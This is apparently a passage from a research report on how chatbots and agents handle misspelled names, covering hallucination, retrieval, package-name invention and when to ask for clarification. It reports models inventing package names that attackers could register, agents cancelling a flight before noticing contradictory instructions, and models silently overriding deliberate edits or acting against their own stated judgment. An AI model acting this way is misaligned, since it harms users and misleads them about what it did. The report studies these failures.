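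A single reply doesn't always show which outcome occurred. If the chatbot writes "Hydrolyzine relaxes your blood vessels", it may have recovered hydralazine and copied the patient's spelling, or it may have accepted a non-existent drug and correctly guessed its effect from the words "blood pressure". A reply that the drug comes as a tablet would be correct for both real drugs. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need questions whose answers differ between the candidate drugs and can't be guessed from the rest of the prompt.

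Ordinary accuracy scores also hide the differences. They count both the question about the label and the invented drug as failures, although only the invented drug could mislead the patient.

Automatic graders can also be too lenient about names. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system for detecting invented facts in answers. The system is told to consider the context and to treat small differences between names, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", as probable typos with a low hallucination score. This is reasonable when an answer misspells the right name, but the same rule could give a low score to an answer about a different person with a similar name.

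### How familiar names suppress "I don't know"

Whether a model expresses uncertainty depends partly on whether it recognizes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Google's small Gemma 2 models, using the names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

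They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. For each component, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity, and the differences were clearest in the middle layers.

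To test whether these components affect the model's answers, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question when they strengthened the unknown-name component. It even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name component made it decline slightly less often. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had to make changes about twice the size of the activation itself, so the experiment shows that these components can affect answers, but not how much they do so in normal use.

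The unknown-name component also reduced how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name, including some that normally retrieve facts about it. A name that seems unfamiliar could therefore make the model more likely to decline to answer and less able to retrieve the facts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default makes the model say it has too little information to answer. Michael Jordan's name activates components for known entities, which suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit active, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer components, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

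The same suppression sometimes happens by mistake. A familiar name can switch off the default even when the model can't recall the fact in question, and the model then makes up an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

This mechanism suggests that misspellings could cause two problems. A typo might make a famous name seem unfamiliar, so that the model declines a question it could have answered. Or a misspelled obscure name might resemble a famous one closely enough to suppress the model's default of declining, and the model could then answer about the famous person instead of the person the user meant, or invent something.

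It isn't clear whether anyone has tested this systematically on misspelled names. Ferrando and colleagues list "Michael Joordan" among the names that activate the unknown-name component, along with the non-existent movie "20 Angry Men". The first example fits the idea that a typo can make a famous name seem unfamiliar to a model. Llama's correct answer about the capital of "Crance" suggests that a model can also recognize a name despite a typo, but each of these is only one example.

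Models often reconstruct a misspelled word only around their middle layers, which is also where known and unknown names are easiest to tell apart. A model might therefore treat a misspelled name as unfamiliar if it recovers the right spelling a few layers too late. This is speculation, but researchers could check it with the same tools.

A direct test would start with names the model can answer questions about, misspell each one in several realistic ways, and record the activity of these components and which of the four outcomes follows. It should also include correctly spelled names of obscure people that differ by one letter from the names of famous people, because otherwise a model that always switched to the famous person would get a perfect score.

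Asking a model whether it recognizes a name would be an unreliable way to find out. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for entities it didn't know.

### Choosing between two similar people

A model that has identified the right candidates still has to choose between them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives the two names, a description that fits both people, and a fact that rules one of them out. In one illustration, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the deciding fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

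The models could not search the web. In a second version of the test, the prompt included profiles of both scientists. The researchers also checked separately whether each model could answer a question about the decisive fact for each scientist.

| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Errors with profiles and less reasoning | Share of less-reasoning errors where the model had both facts |
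|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 78% |

(The last column covers the names-only version. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect the fact that Gemini helped write the questions.)

Guessing would produce errors half the time, so DeepSeek's 37.2% error rate is poor. The last column shows that in over half of their errors, the models had answered both of the separate questions correctly. A few of those correct answers may have been lucky, but the models evidently had many of the facts they needed and failed to apply them. When given the profiles, they almost always chose correctly.

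In every model setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning made errors on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. This is probably because models have more facts about famous people and so can rule them out more easily. The result is only weak evidence against over-correction toward famous names, because the prompt had already supplied the less famous name.

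The errors also showed little sign of uncertainty. Methods that estimate uncertainty, for example by checking whether repeated answers agree, rated Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers as more uncertain than its right ones only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that mixes up two people may therefore be unlikely to express uncertainty.

Scientist QA is easier in some ways than answering a question that contains a misspelled name. Both names are spelled correctly, one of them is always right, and the task includes a fact that identifies which. A model asked about "Mary Curry" has to come up with the candidates itself, consider that the name may be correct, and often do without such a fact. It can also decline to answer or ask whom the user means, whereas Scientist QA forces a choice. Hu and colleagues' error rates therefore don't estimate how often models mishandle misspelled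 names, but they do suggest that coming up with the right person doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### When the search fails before the model answers

Profiles eliminated nearly all the errors in Scientist QA, but a chatbot that searches for documents has to find the right ones using the name the user typed. It typically turns the question into a search query and passes the highest-ranked documents to the model. If the misspelled name brings up the wrong documents, the model may receive nothing about the right entity.

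Basic keyword search looks for the exact words in the query, so "hydrolyzine" would match only pages that contain the same misspelling. In dense search, a model converts the query and every document into vectors, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Dense search can match different words with similar meanings, but a typo can still move the query's vector away from the right documents.

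Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, measured the damage by misspelling one keyword in each query. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries that average six words, a standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell by these amounts:

| Search model | Loss from one misspelled keyword |
|---|---|
| Contriever (older design) | about 42% |
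| DIVER and ReasonEmbed (built for searches that need reasoning) | about 27% |
| BGE-M3 (older design) | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE (general-purpose, built on language models) | 6% to 12% |

These losses apply only to queries that contain a typo, and most queries don't. If 6% of words contain an error, about 31% of six-word queries would contain at least one, so the average loss over all queries would be roughly a third of these figures. A typo in a name probably does more harm than the average typo, because the name is often the only word that identifies the right document, but the study didn't test names separately.

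Replacing a word with a synonym lowered scores on the same queries by 22% to 27%, a larger drop than a typo caused in the best systems. Some of the automatically generated synonyms were bad, as in "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Even so, the result suggests that "correcting" a query to the wrong word could do more harm than leaving the typo in.

Poor search results can lead to wrong answers. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that decide when to search. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model and Contriever as the search model, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on one set of questions and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. On the first set, the system averaged 2.16 searches per question without errors and 2.23 with them, so it didn't make up for bad results by searching much more. Typos hurt Contriever more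 than any other search model in Li and colleagues' test, so newer systems should lose less accuracy. Some of the loss may also come from Llama misreading the misspelled questions.

One remedy for misspelled names is to compare spellings as well as meanings (dense search). *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "Montegomery", which may not be close to "Montgomery" in a dense search. A search that compares short runs of letters finds the match easily, because six of the eight three-letter runs in "Montgomery" also appear in "Montegomery". But "OKC" and "Oklahoma City" have no such runs in common, so matching them requires dense search.

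The study matched names using both dense search and letter search, taking 30 candidates from each. Dense search alone with 30 candidates was less accurate on every set of names. With 60, it did equally well on average but still missed more of the short names. On place names without a country or region, accuracy fell by about a point. The letter search therefore helped mostly by finding the same matches with less computation.

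A search that compares letters would make things worse for the patient taking hydralazine. "Hydrolyzine" shares six three-letter sequences with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and only four with hydralazine, so the search would rank hydroxyzine first. The chatbot could then cite a reliable page about the wrong drug, which would make the mistake harder to spot. A safer system would retrieve pages about both drugs and let the model check them against the phrase "for blood pressure". This would resemble the version of Scientist QA with profiles, in which the models made almost no errors.

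### Wrong names in software

A wrong name can cause direct harm when a chatbot writes code. Programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that an installer downloads from a public registry by exact name. The installation fails if no package has the wrong name, but if an attacker has registered it, the installer may download malicious code.

A wrong name can come from the user or from the model. For example, a user might ask how to install "reqeusts", a misspelling of the popular Python package "requests". But the best-known research is about packages that models invent, even when the user has misspelled nothing.

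*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models suggest software packages that don't exist. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the study's 16 models produced 576,000 code samples, and 19.7% of the packages they suggested didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The security company Socket gives the study's averages as 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones. Only 38% of the invented names were similar to real ones, so most of them don't look like misspellings.

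Newer models seem to do better, but they still invent package names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave newer models prompts from real chatbot conversations and found that they invented fewer packages than older models, and that most of the invented names came up only once. However, *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an article on a security company's website, reports a test in which five recent models all invented the same 127 names. Both findings could be right, because a rare name has more chances to recur in a larger test. The shared names are more dangerous because an attacker can predict them.

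Language models invent fewer package names when they can look packages up. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models suggested didn't exist, and giving the models retrieved information lowered this to 11.5%. Some of these models were very small, so the rates are probably higher than those of leading chatbots. Without a correction for Python's built-in modules, the 24.7% would have been 32.3%.

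Looking up a package name offers less protection when the user has misspelled it. If a chatbot copies "reqeusts" into an installation command, checking the registry reveals the mistake only if nobody has registered that spelling. If somebody has, the lookup finds the wrong package, and the chatbot has to compare what that package does with what the user is trying to do.

The rates for invented packages don't indicate how often models would copy a misspelled name such as "reqeusts" from the user. A model that rarely invents names could still fail to question one that the user supplied, and the reverse is also possible.

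## When to correct, when to ask and when to take the words literally

When a user types an odd word, a chatbot can answer the request they probably meant, ask what they meant, or take the word literally. Correcting every odd word would be a mistake, because users sometimes mean what they typed. The best choice depends on how likely the chatbot's guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

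### Small edits that should change the answer

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models notice small edits that change a task. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit 50 programming problems from LeetCode, changing one important word at a time, such as "max" to "min", up to ten times per problem. Models then wrote code for each altered problem, and the researchers ran it on the original problem's tests. Code that still passed had probably ignored the edits. By this measure, models reacted to the edits only 54% of the time.

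That figure is rough. It averages over up to ten edits per problem, although the researchers describe it in the paper's summary as the effect of a single edit. It also covers only three of the six models, because they tested the three reasoning models on just one version of the test, in which a neutral word replaced each function's name. Models also failed roughly 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems, so some of the apparent reactions were ordinary mistakes. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may have kept the same correct solution.

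The function names matter because they could contradict the edit. A problem that now asked for the minimum might still come with a function called something like "maxProfit", and a careful reader might well decide that "min" was the mistake. With neutral names, the share of code that failed the old tests rose to 66%. Part of that rise may reflect the information lost with the original names, since neutral names also lowered pass rates when the researchers only deleted words.

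Three models still passed the old tests about 85% of the time after the researchers deleted most of the words in the prompt. The paper describes the loss as 90%, but in its detailed method each step removes 10% of the remaining words, which comes to only 65% after ten steps. With so little left, the best response might have been a question, but the researchers required code. The models could fill the gaps partly because these are well-known problems, and the same familiarity may make them overlook a changed word.

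### Over-correction

Ignoring a deliberate change is a form of over-correction. One of the LeetCode problems defines a segment as an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Ismailov and Asanova changed "characters" to "morphemes", the smallest meaningful parts of words. A reasoning model repeated the new word in its notes but then wrote the usual code for characters. That would help a user who had typed "morphemes" by mistake, but a user who meant it would get the wrong code, with nothing in it to show that the model had made a choice.

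In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change information that contradicts what they learned in training. They gave nine open models short lists of facts to turn into sentences. Some facts were true, and others had the wrong names or dates swapped in. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored how faithfully each sentence matched the list.

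The models were almost as faithful to false facts as to true ones, scoring only 0.05 lower on a scale from 1 to 5. But they clearly over-corrected in some cases. When the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value exactly. Such errors can occur even when the average difference is small. If each one lowered a score from 5 to 1, one in about 80 sentences would account for the whole difference.

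But the difference may come from the grading rather than the models. Compared with human graders, the grader Kimi K3 favored true facts over false ones by more than 0.05. Another grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the difference at 0.18 but agreed less well with people. The models also often failed to recognize false facts, because many concerned local Czech and Slovak subjects. When the medium and large models did judge a list to be false, however, they were about as faithful or slightly more so.

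This is good evidence that models can preserve surprising content when instructed to. It is less informative about how they handle a question like "When was Mary Curry born?", where the user gives no such instruction and the name could plausibly be misspelled.

Some tasks require a model to take the text literally even without an instruction, because the odd spelling is part of what the user is asking about. Someone who asks whether "recieve" is spelled correctly needs an answer about that exact spelling. The same applies to copying a serial number, proofreading a letter or checking whether a web address is genuine.

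### Errors that leave no trace

An ordinary typo like "Przie" shows that something went wrong and keeps most of the intended letters. Autocorrect can remove both clues. *Correcting Real-Word Spelling Errors* (2023) notes that users can also introduce real-word errors by choosing the wrong suggestion from a spelling program's list. Phones may now change more than single words. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses language models to correct what people type on phones, so a chatbot could receive text that another model has already made fluent.

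For the noisy channel, autocorrect adds a second step to the likelihood:

P(text | intended) = Σ P(typed | intended) × P(text | typed)

The sum covers everything the user might have typed before autocorrect changed it. Suppose the patient who takes hydralazine for blood pressure types "hydrolyzine" again, but this time the phone changes it to "hydroxyzine", the antihistamine. The text now differs from the intended word by three letters instead of two, and it is spelled correctly. A chatbot that looked only for misspellings would miss the error. To catch it, the chatbot would have to notice that hydroxyzine is an odd drug to take for blood pressure.

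No published study seems to have run messages through a real phone's autocorrect and measured how a chatbot's answers changed. The closest test is *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, which used 384 multiple-choice questions and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. The software that converts typed sounds into Japanese characters can choose a different word that sounds the same as the intended one. These valid but wrong words lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 60.9% to 60.5%. Typing errors made before the conversion often produced nonsense, and they lowered accuracy by 4.7 points for swapped letters and 6.7 points for wrong letters.

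One question asked which Nintendo console "currently" had a controller with eight buttons. The conversion error turned "currently" into "original sin", but the model still answered correctly because the rest of the question gave enough information. The study may also understate the harm, because the wrong words came from a prepared list and it isn't clear what happened to questions that contained none of the listed words.

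Joshi and colleagues tested models on English health tasks. Replacing words with others that sound alike did more harm than typos when the models answered questions about medical notes, but less when they sorted text into categories. Many of the replacements were unnatural, though, such as "deed" for "did". None of these tests focused on names, where an autocorrected word can fit the sentence but refer to the wrong person or drug.

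### A rule for asking

Researchers have long treated the choice between acting and asking as a decision under uncertainty. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with an early version of this approach from 2000. Their system estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, then chooses the option with the best expected result.

A simple rule follows from this. Let p be the probability that the chatbot's best reading is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking, including the user's time and annoyance. Acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, and if the user's reply settles the matter, there is no further loss. So the chatbot should ask when

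(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) define "expected regret" as how much worse an agent can expect to do by acting now than by acting with full information. It depends on whether the action would be right, so a chatbot doesn't need to ask whether "moud" meant "mold" or "mould", since the same answer would be right for either.

Suppose a user types "hydrolyzine" and the conversation makes the chatbot 95% sure that they mean hydralazine. If the user only wants to know how the drug works, a wrong answer might be 10 times as bad as the inconvenience of asking which drug they mean. The expected harm of answering is then 0.05 × 10, or half that of asking, so the chatbot should answer. If the user has told an agent, a system that can take actions such as placing orders, to buy more of the drug, a mistake might be 1,000 times as bad as asking.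 The expected harm of acting is then 50 times that of asking, so the agent should ask, even though the spelling and the probability are the same as before.

There is also a middle course, which is to act while stating the assumed reading, as in "Assuming you mean hydralazine, it relaxes your blood vessels." Suppose the extra words cost the user 0.1, the user notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time, and putting it right then costs 1. The expected costs are:

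| | Act silently | Act and state the reading | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the drug | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Order the drug | 50 | 10.1 | 1 |

These figures are all invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Telling the user how the model interpreted the request works well when the user can easily spot and undo a mistake. It works poorly for an order, even one the user can cancel, because some users won't notice the mistake in time.

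Another option is to cover every likely reading. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, 125 people imagined a customer asking a bartender which drinks were available. When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, people tended to list every drink if there were few and to ask a question if there were many. Similarly, if a misspelling could mean either hydralazine or hydroxyzine, a chatbot could explain both in two sentences, but it couldn't sensibly cover twenty people named Curry.

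People also consider how serious a mistake would be, though perhaps less than they should under the rule. In a second experiment, people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one. They rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet.

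### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that a chatbot that is 95% sure is right about 95% of the time. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time. Explaining the drug without stating an assumption then has an expected loss of 2, so asking would have been better. Stating the assumption has an expected loss of only 0.66 and is still the best choice. Stating assumptions is therefore useful when a model's confidence is unreliable.

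When a mistake could do serious harm, the agent's probabilities must be much more accurate. With a possible loss of 1,000, an agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99.9% sure. An agent that was 99.95% sure would place the order, but if it were really right 99% of the time, the expected loss would be 10, ten times the loss from asking. Confidence at this level is also hard to check, because a developer would need about 3,000 such cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is wrong less than once in 1,000. For orders, payments and deletions, it seems safer to require confirmation of any doubtful name, however sure the agent is.

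A fixed confidence threshold can't replace the rule because, under the assumptions above, the right threshold is 90% for explaining the drug and 99.9% for ordering it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models estimate the probability of each thing a user might want, simulate replies to possible questions, and ask only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar method completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including prompting the model alone. These results suggest that models' probability estimates are already good enough to help, at least when the possible readings are few and known in advance.

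### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that address the same trade-off. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to attempt an unclear request and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is impossible without that information.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid long waits for human input, for example by keeping its choices clear and reversible. But it asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

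These instructions fit the two drug examples well. Neither company gives a number for how sure a model should be, so the result depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty and how serious a mistake would be.

### Whether models ask when they should

Models usually ask too few clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who is Ben Stone?", which is ambiguous because several characters have that name. Most models recognized a majority of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each was ambiguous, but when told to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant documents made them ask even less often, although the documents didn't remove the ambiguity.

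The prompts asked for an answer, which would have discouraged clarifying questions, and the newest model tested was GPT-4.1. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a chatbot that asked for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity would ask far too often. The models' judgments of ambiguity would need calibrating before a chatbot could use them to decide when to ask.

Agents vary much more in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 office tasks with important details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came about halfway through the task on average. By then, an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

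*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than unclear programming tasks required. Reasoning improved their code but didn't make them ask more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

Asking also helps only if the model uses the reply. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test with ambiguous financial questions, being able to ask improved accuracy for only two of twelve models. GPT-4o asked about the right kind of ambiguity 94% of the time, more often than GPT-5, but did not use the answers effectively. Seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, showed much the same pattern, though with only 50 questions per condition, the test could have missed modest gains. If asking prevents a mistake with probability r, the rule for asking becomes r(1 − p)L > c, so asking is less worthwhile when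 a model ignores replies.

The most worrying results come from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, because of a small change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. When the change made the requested action ambiguous, no model got more than 53.3% of the pairs right, though there were only about 30 such pairs.

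The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as sending money or deleting a file, than when it only involved reporting information. They correctly held back 58.5% of the time when the task involved a change and 61.8% when it only involved reporting. A mistaken change isn't always serious, and a wrong report can do harm too, but under the rule we would still expect more caution with actions that are hard to undo. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

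None of these studies seems to have tested misspelled requests, and they don't include the strongest models of late 2026. A direct test could put the same misspelled drug name into a general question and an order. It should also include correctly spelled rare names, because a model that questions every unfamiliar name would annoy people with unusual names.

### General remedies

Correcting typos in the prompt before the model answers can help with common words, but it puts rare names at risk because correctors tend to replace unfamiliar words with familiar ones. If a corrector changes "Beatty" to "Beauty", the model loses the evidence it needs to recover the name. Correction can also fail with ordinary words. Lee and Lee found that a Korean grammar corrector lowered accuracy on questions with wrong letters.

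Using a language model as the corrector produces more fluent text, but the result isn't always what the user meant. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the wording and structure of sentences while keeping them grammatical. *On the (In)Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Chinese Text Correction* (2023) describes a worse case, in which a model corrects the wrong part of a sentence and changes its meaning.

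Numbers are especially vulnerable to errors that go unnoticed. In *Large Language Models for Simultaneous Named Entity Extraction and Spelling Correction* (2024), researchers deliberately garbled the address on a Japanese shop receipt. A model trained on such receipts restored most of the characters, but it left a Latin "T" in place of a similar-looking Japanese character and gave the last number as 2 instead of 4. The wrong number looks normal, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it without seeing the original.

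A safer system would give the model both the original text and the suggested correction. It could also look up unfamiliar words, as *C-LLM* (2024) suggests for words too new for a corrector to recognize. For names, it should look up both spellings, because finding a famous person with a similar name doesn't show that the typed name is wrong.

Another remedy is to train models on text with errors. The examples would need to include misspelled names, which are often rare in collections of real typos. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of over 40,000 typos from Wikipedia contains few names. A model trained on it would learn much more about misspelled ordinary words than about misspelled names.

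A model may also learn to ignore small differences in general if every slightly altered prompt in its training data has the same answer as the original. Ismailov and Asanova recommend rewarding models for giving the same answer despite harmless noise and for changing it when an edit changes the task. For names, that would mean training on both misspelled names of famous people and correctly spelled names of obscure people.

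*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a third approach, which lowers the model's score for every output token outside a list of allowed answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. The tests used small models and prompts with irregular spacing. The spacing cut Gemma3 1B's accuracy on one test from 43% to zero. Combining the method with a prompt that listed the possible answers restored accuracy to just over 40%.

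This probably fixed the form of the answers more than the model's understanding. Even random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests the model gave answers in a form the grading program didn't accept. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, which doesn't exist for most questions about people. Where a list does exist, such as a pharmacy's products, forcing the model to choose from it would turn every unlisted name into a listed one. The list would need a "none of these" option, which should lead the system to ask the user.

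## What intent inference under noise implies for alignment

A chatbot that explains the wrong drug because of a typo may still have been trying to help. That matters for intent alignment, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI system is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aims rather than its knowledge.

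Suppose again that a patient types "hydrolyzine", meaning the blood pressure drug hydralazine. If the chatbot explains the antihistamine hydroxyzine because that was its best guess, the answer is wrong, but the chatbot is as well aligned as a human assistant who misheard. Better spelling correction would make it more useful but not more aligned. But if the chatbot works out that the patient means hydralazine and still gives a worse answer because the message looks careless, better spelling correction won't help.

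*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a broader definition of alignment, in which agents must both understand their users' intentions and robustly achieve them, so both of the chatbot's bad answers would count as alignment failures. The narrower definition is more useful here because misunderstanding a request and failing to act on it need different remedies. A misunderstanding can still be an alignment failure under the narrower definition, because trying to do what someone wants includes finding out what that is when a mistake would be serious.

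### Telling misunderstanding from failure to act

One way to tell whether a model misunderstood a request is to have it restate the request, then compare the restatement with what it does. The restatement and the answer should come from separate conversations, because writing out a corrected version can itself change the answer, as it did with Zhuo and colleagues' shuffled math problems. For the patient's question, the possible results include:

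| Restatement | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How does hydralazine work? | Explains hydralazine | The model understood and acted on it |
| How does hydroxyzine work? | Explains hydroxyzine | The model misunderstood |
| How does hydralazine work? | Explains hydroxyzine, or refuses | The model understood but didn't act on it |
| How does hydroxyzine work? | Explains hydralazine | The restatement is a poor guide to what the model understood |

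Researchers would need to repeat this several times with the clean and the misspelled message, since a single mismatch could be chance.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, used a similar design to study how models use tools such as search engines. They asked each model which tools a task would need, without letting it do the task, and separately let it do the task with any tools or none. On 398 tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5's answer was correct 68% of the time, but in two-thirds of those cases it used a tool anyway. Some of those calls may have been sensible double-checking, because a tool can be useful without being necessary. The restatement test avoids this problem if the request has only one right answer.

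*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games earned less than they would have by making the best choice given their own beliefs, even beliefs they had stated. It also found that how well a model states a belief can vary independently of how much that belief guides its actions. So when a model correctly restates a request that contains typos, this shows that it could recover the intended request, but not that it used the recovered request when answering.

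Some evidence suggests a similar separation in refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for directions in models' activations that represent how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, these two directions were about 81° apart, or nearly independent. A typo could therefore affect the refusal without changing the model's representation of how harmful the request is. But the four models in the study differed in what their refusals depended on, so this may not apply to every model.

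### The argument from surface form

The results on typos suggest an argument about what models have learned:

1. An aligned assistant acts on what its user wants.
2. The text of a message is imperfect evidence of what the user wants, and should affect the assistant's actions only as evidence.
3. Models usually recover the meaning of a message that contains typos.
4. Some of their decisions change anyway.

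Therefore, some learned behavior depends on the surface form of the text and not just on its meaning.

The most direct evidence comes from David and colleagues, who found that models interpreted clean and corrupted prompts the same way more often than they gave equivalent answers. In at least 18% of pairs, the model interpreted both prompts the same way but answered them differently. However, many of the corrupted prompts had far more typos than ordinary typing does, and a judge model inferred the interpretations from the answers. A separate restatement of each prompt would have been better evidence.

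The argument fails if the decisions would have changed even without the typos. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends two controls, rerunning the unchanged prompt and making a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, that changes a similar share of the tokens. Only the rerun is essential to this argument, and David and colleagues' test lacked it. If paraphrases change as many decisions as typos do, the conclusion still holds, because a paraphrase also changes the surface form.

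Some apparent changes also come from the grading. One model's refusal label changed between reruns for 81 prompts, and Larsen traced at least nine of those changes to the judge alone. At ordinary typo rates, refusals may change no more often than they do between reruns. The evidence that typos have an effect is somewhat better for medical advice, where they changed the recommendation to manage at home more often than reruns did.

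The typos must also leave the meaning intact. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to small changes in prompts, three experts checked samples of the edits most likely to alter the meaning, including typos. Without such a check, a model's new answer could be correct because the edit changed the question.

A typo can also be legitimate evidence about the user, as when suddenly garbled writing is a sign of a medical emergency. So even if a model restates a request the same way with and without the typo, its answers should match only if the typo also leaves unchanged everything else that should affect the answer. Human judgments could provide a standard for this, but Gourabathina and colleagues didn't test typos when they compared models' treatment advice with people's.

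Many of the models in these studies are small or old. Newer ones may recover meaning more often and change their decisions less. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on exam questions at a 10% typo rate. But GPT-5.5's unnecessary tool calls suggest that fairly recent models still sometimes act against their own stated judgment, although that evidence doesn't come from typo tests.

The argument seems sound for some small models with heavy typos, but weaker for ordinary typos and for the strongest models of late 2026. Even where it holds, it doesn't show that a model has the wrong goal. If typos change decisions in both directions about equally, as they did for refusals in David and colleagues' test, the model seems unreliable rather than badly motivated. A consistent shift, such as less careful answers for people who spell badly, would be more worrying because it could mean that training rewarded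 something other than doing what users want.

### Instructions as evidence of a goal

Alignment researchers have a formal model that closely resembles the noisy channel. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot, which could be any AI system. Both get the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, but only the human knows what the goal is. The robot learns about it from what the human does:

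P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

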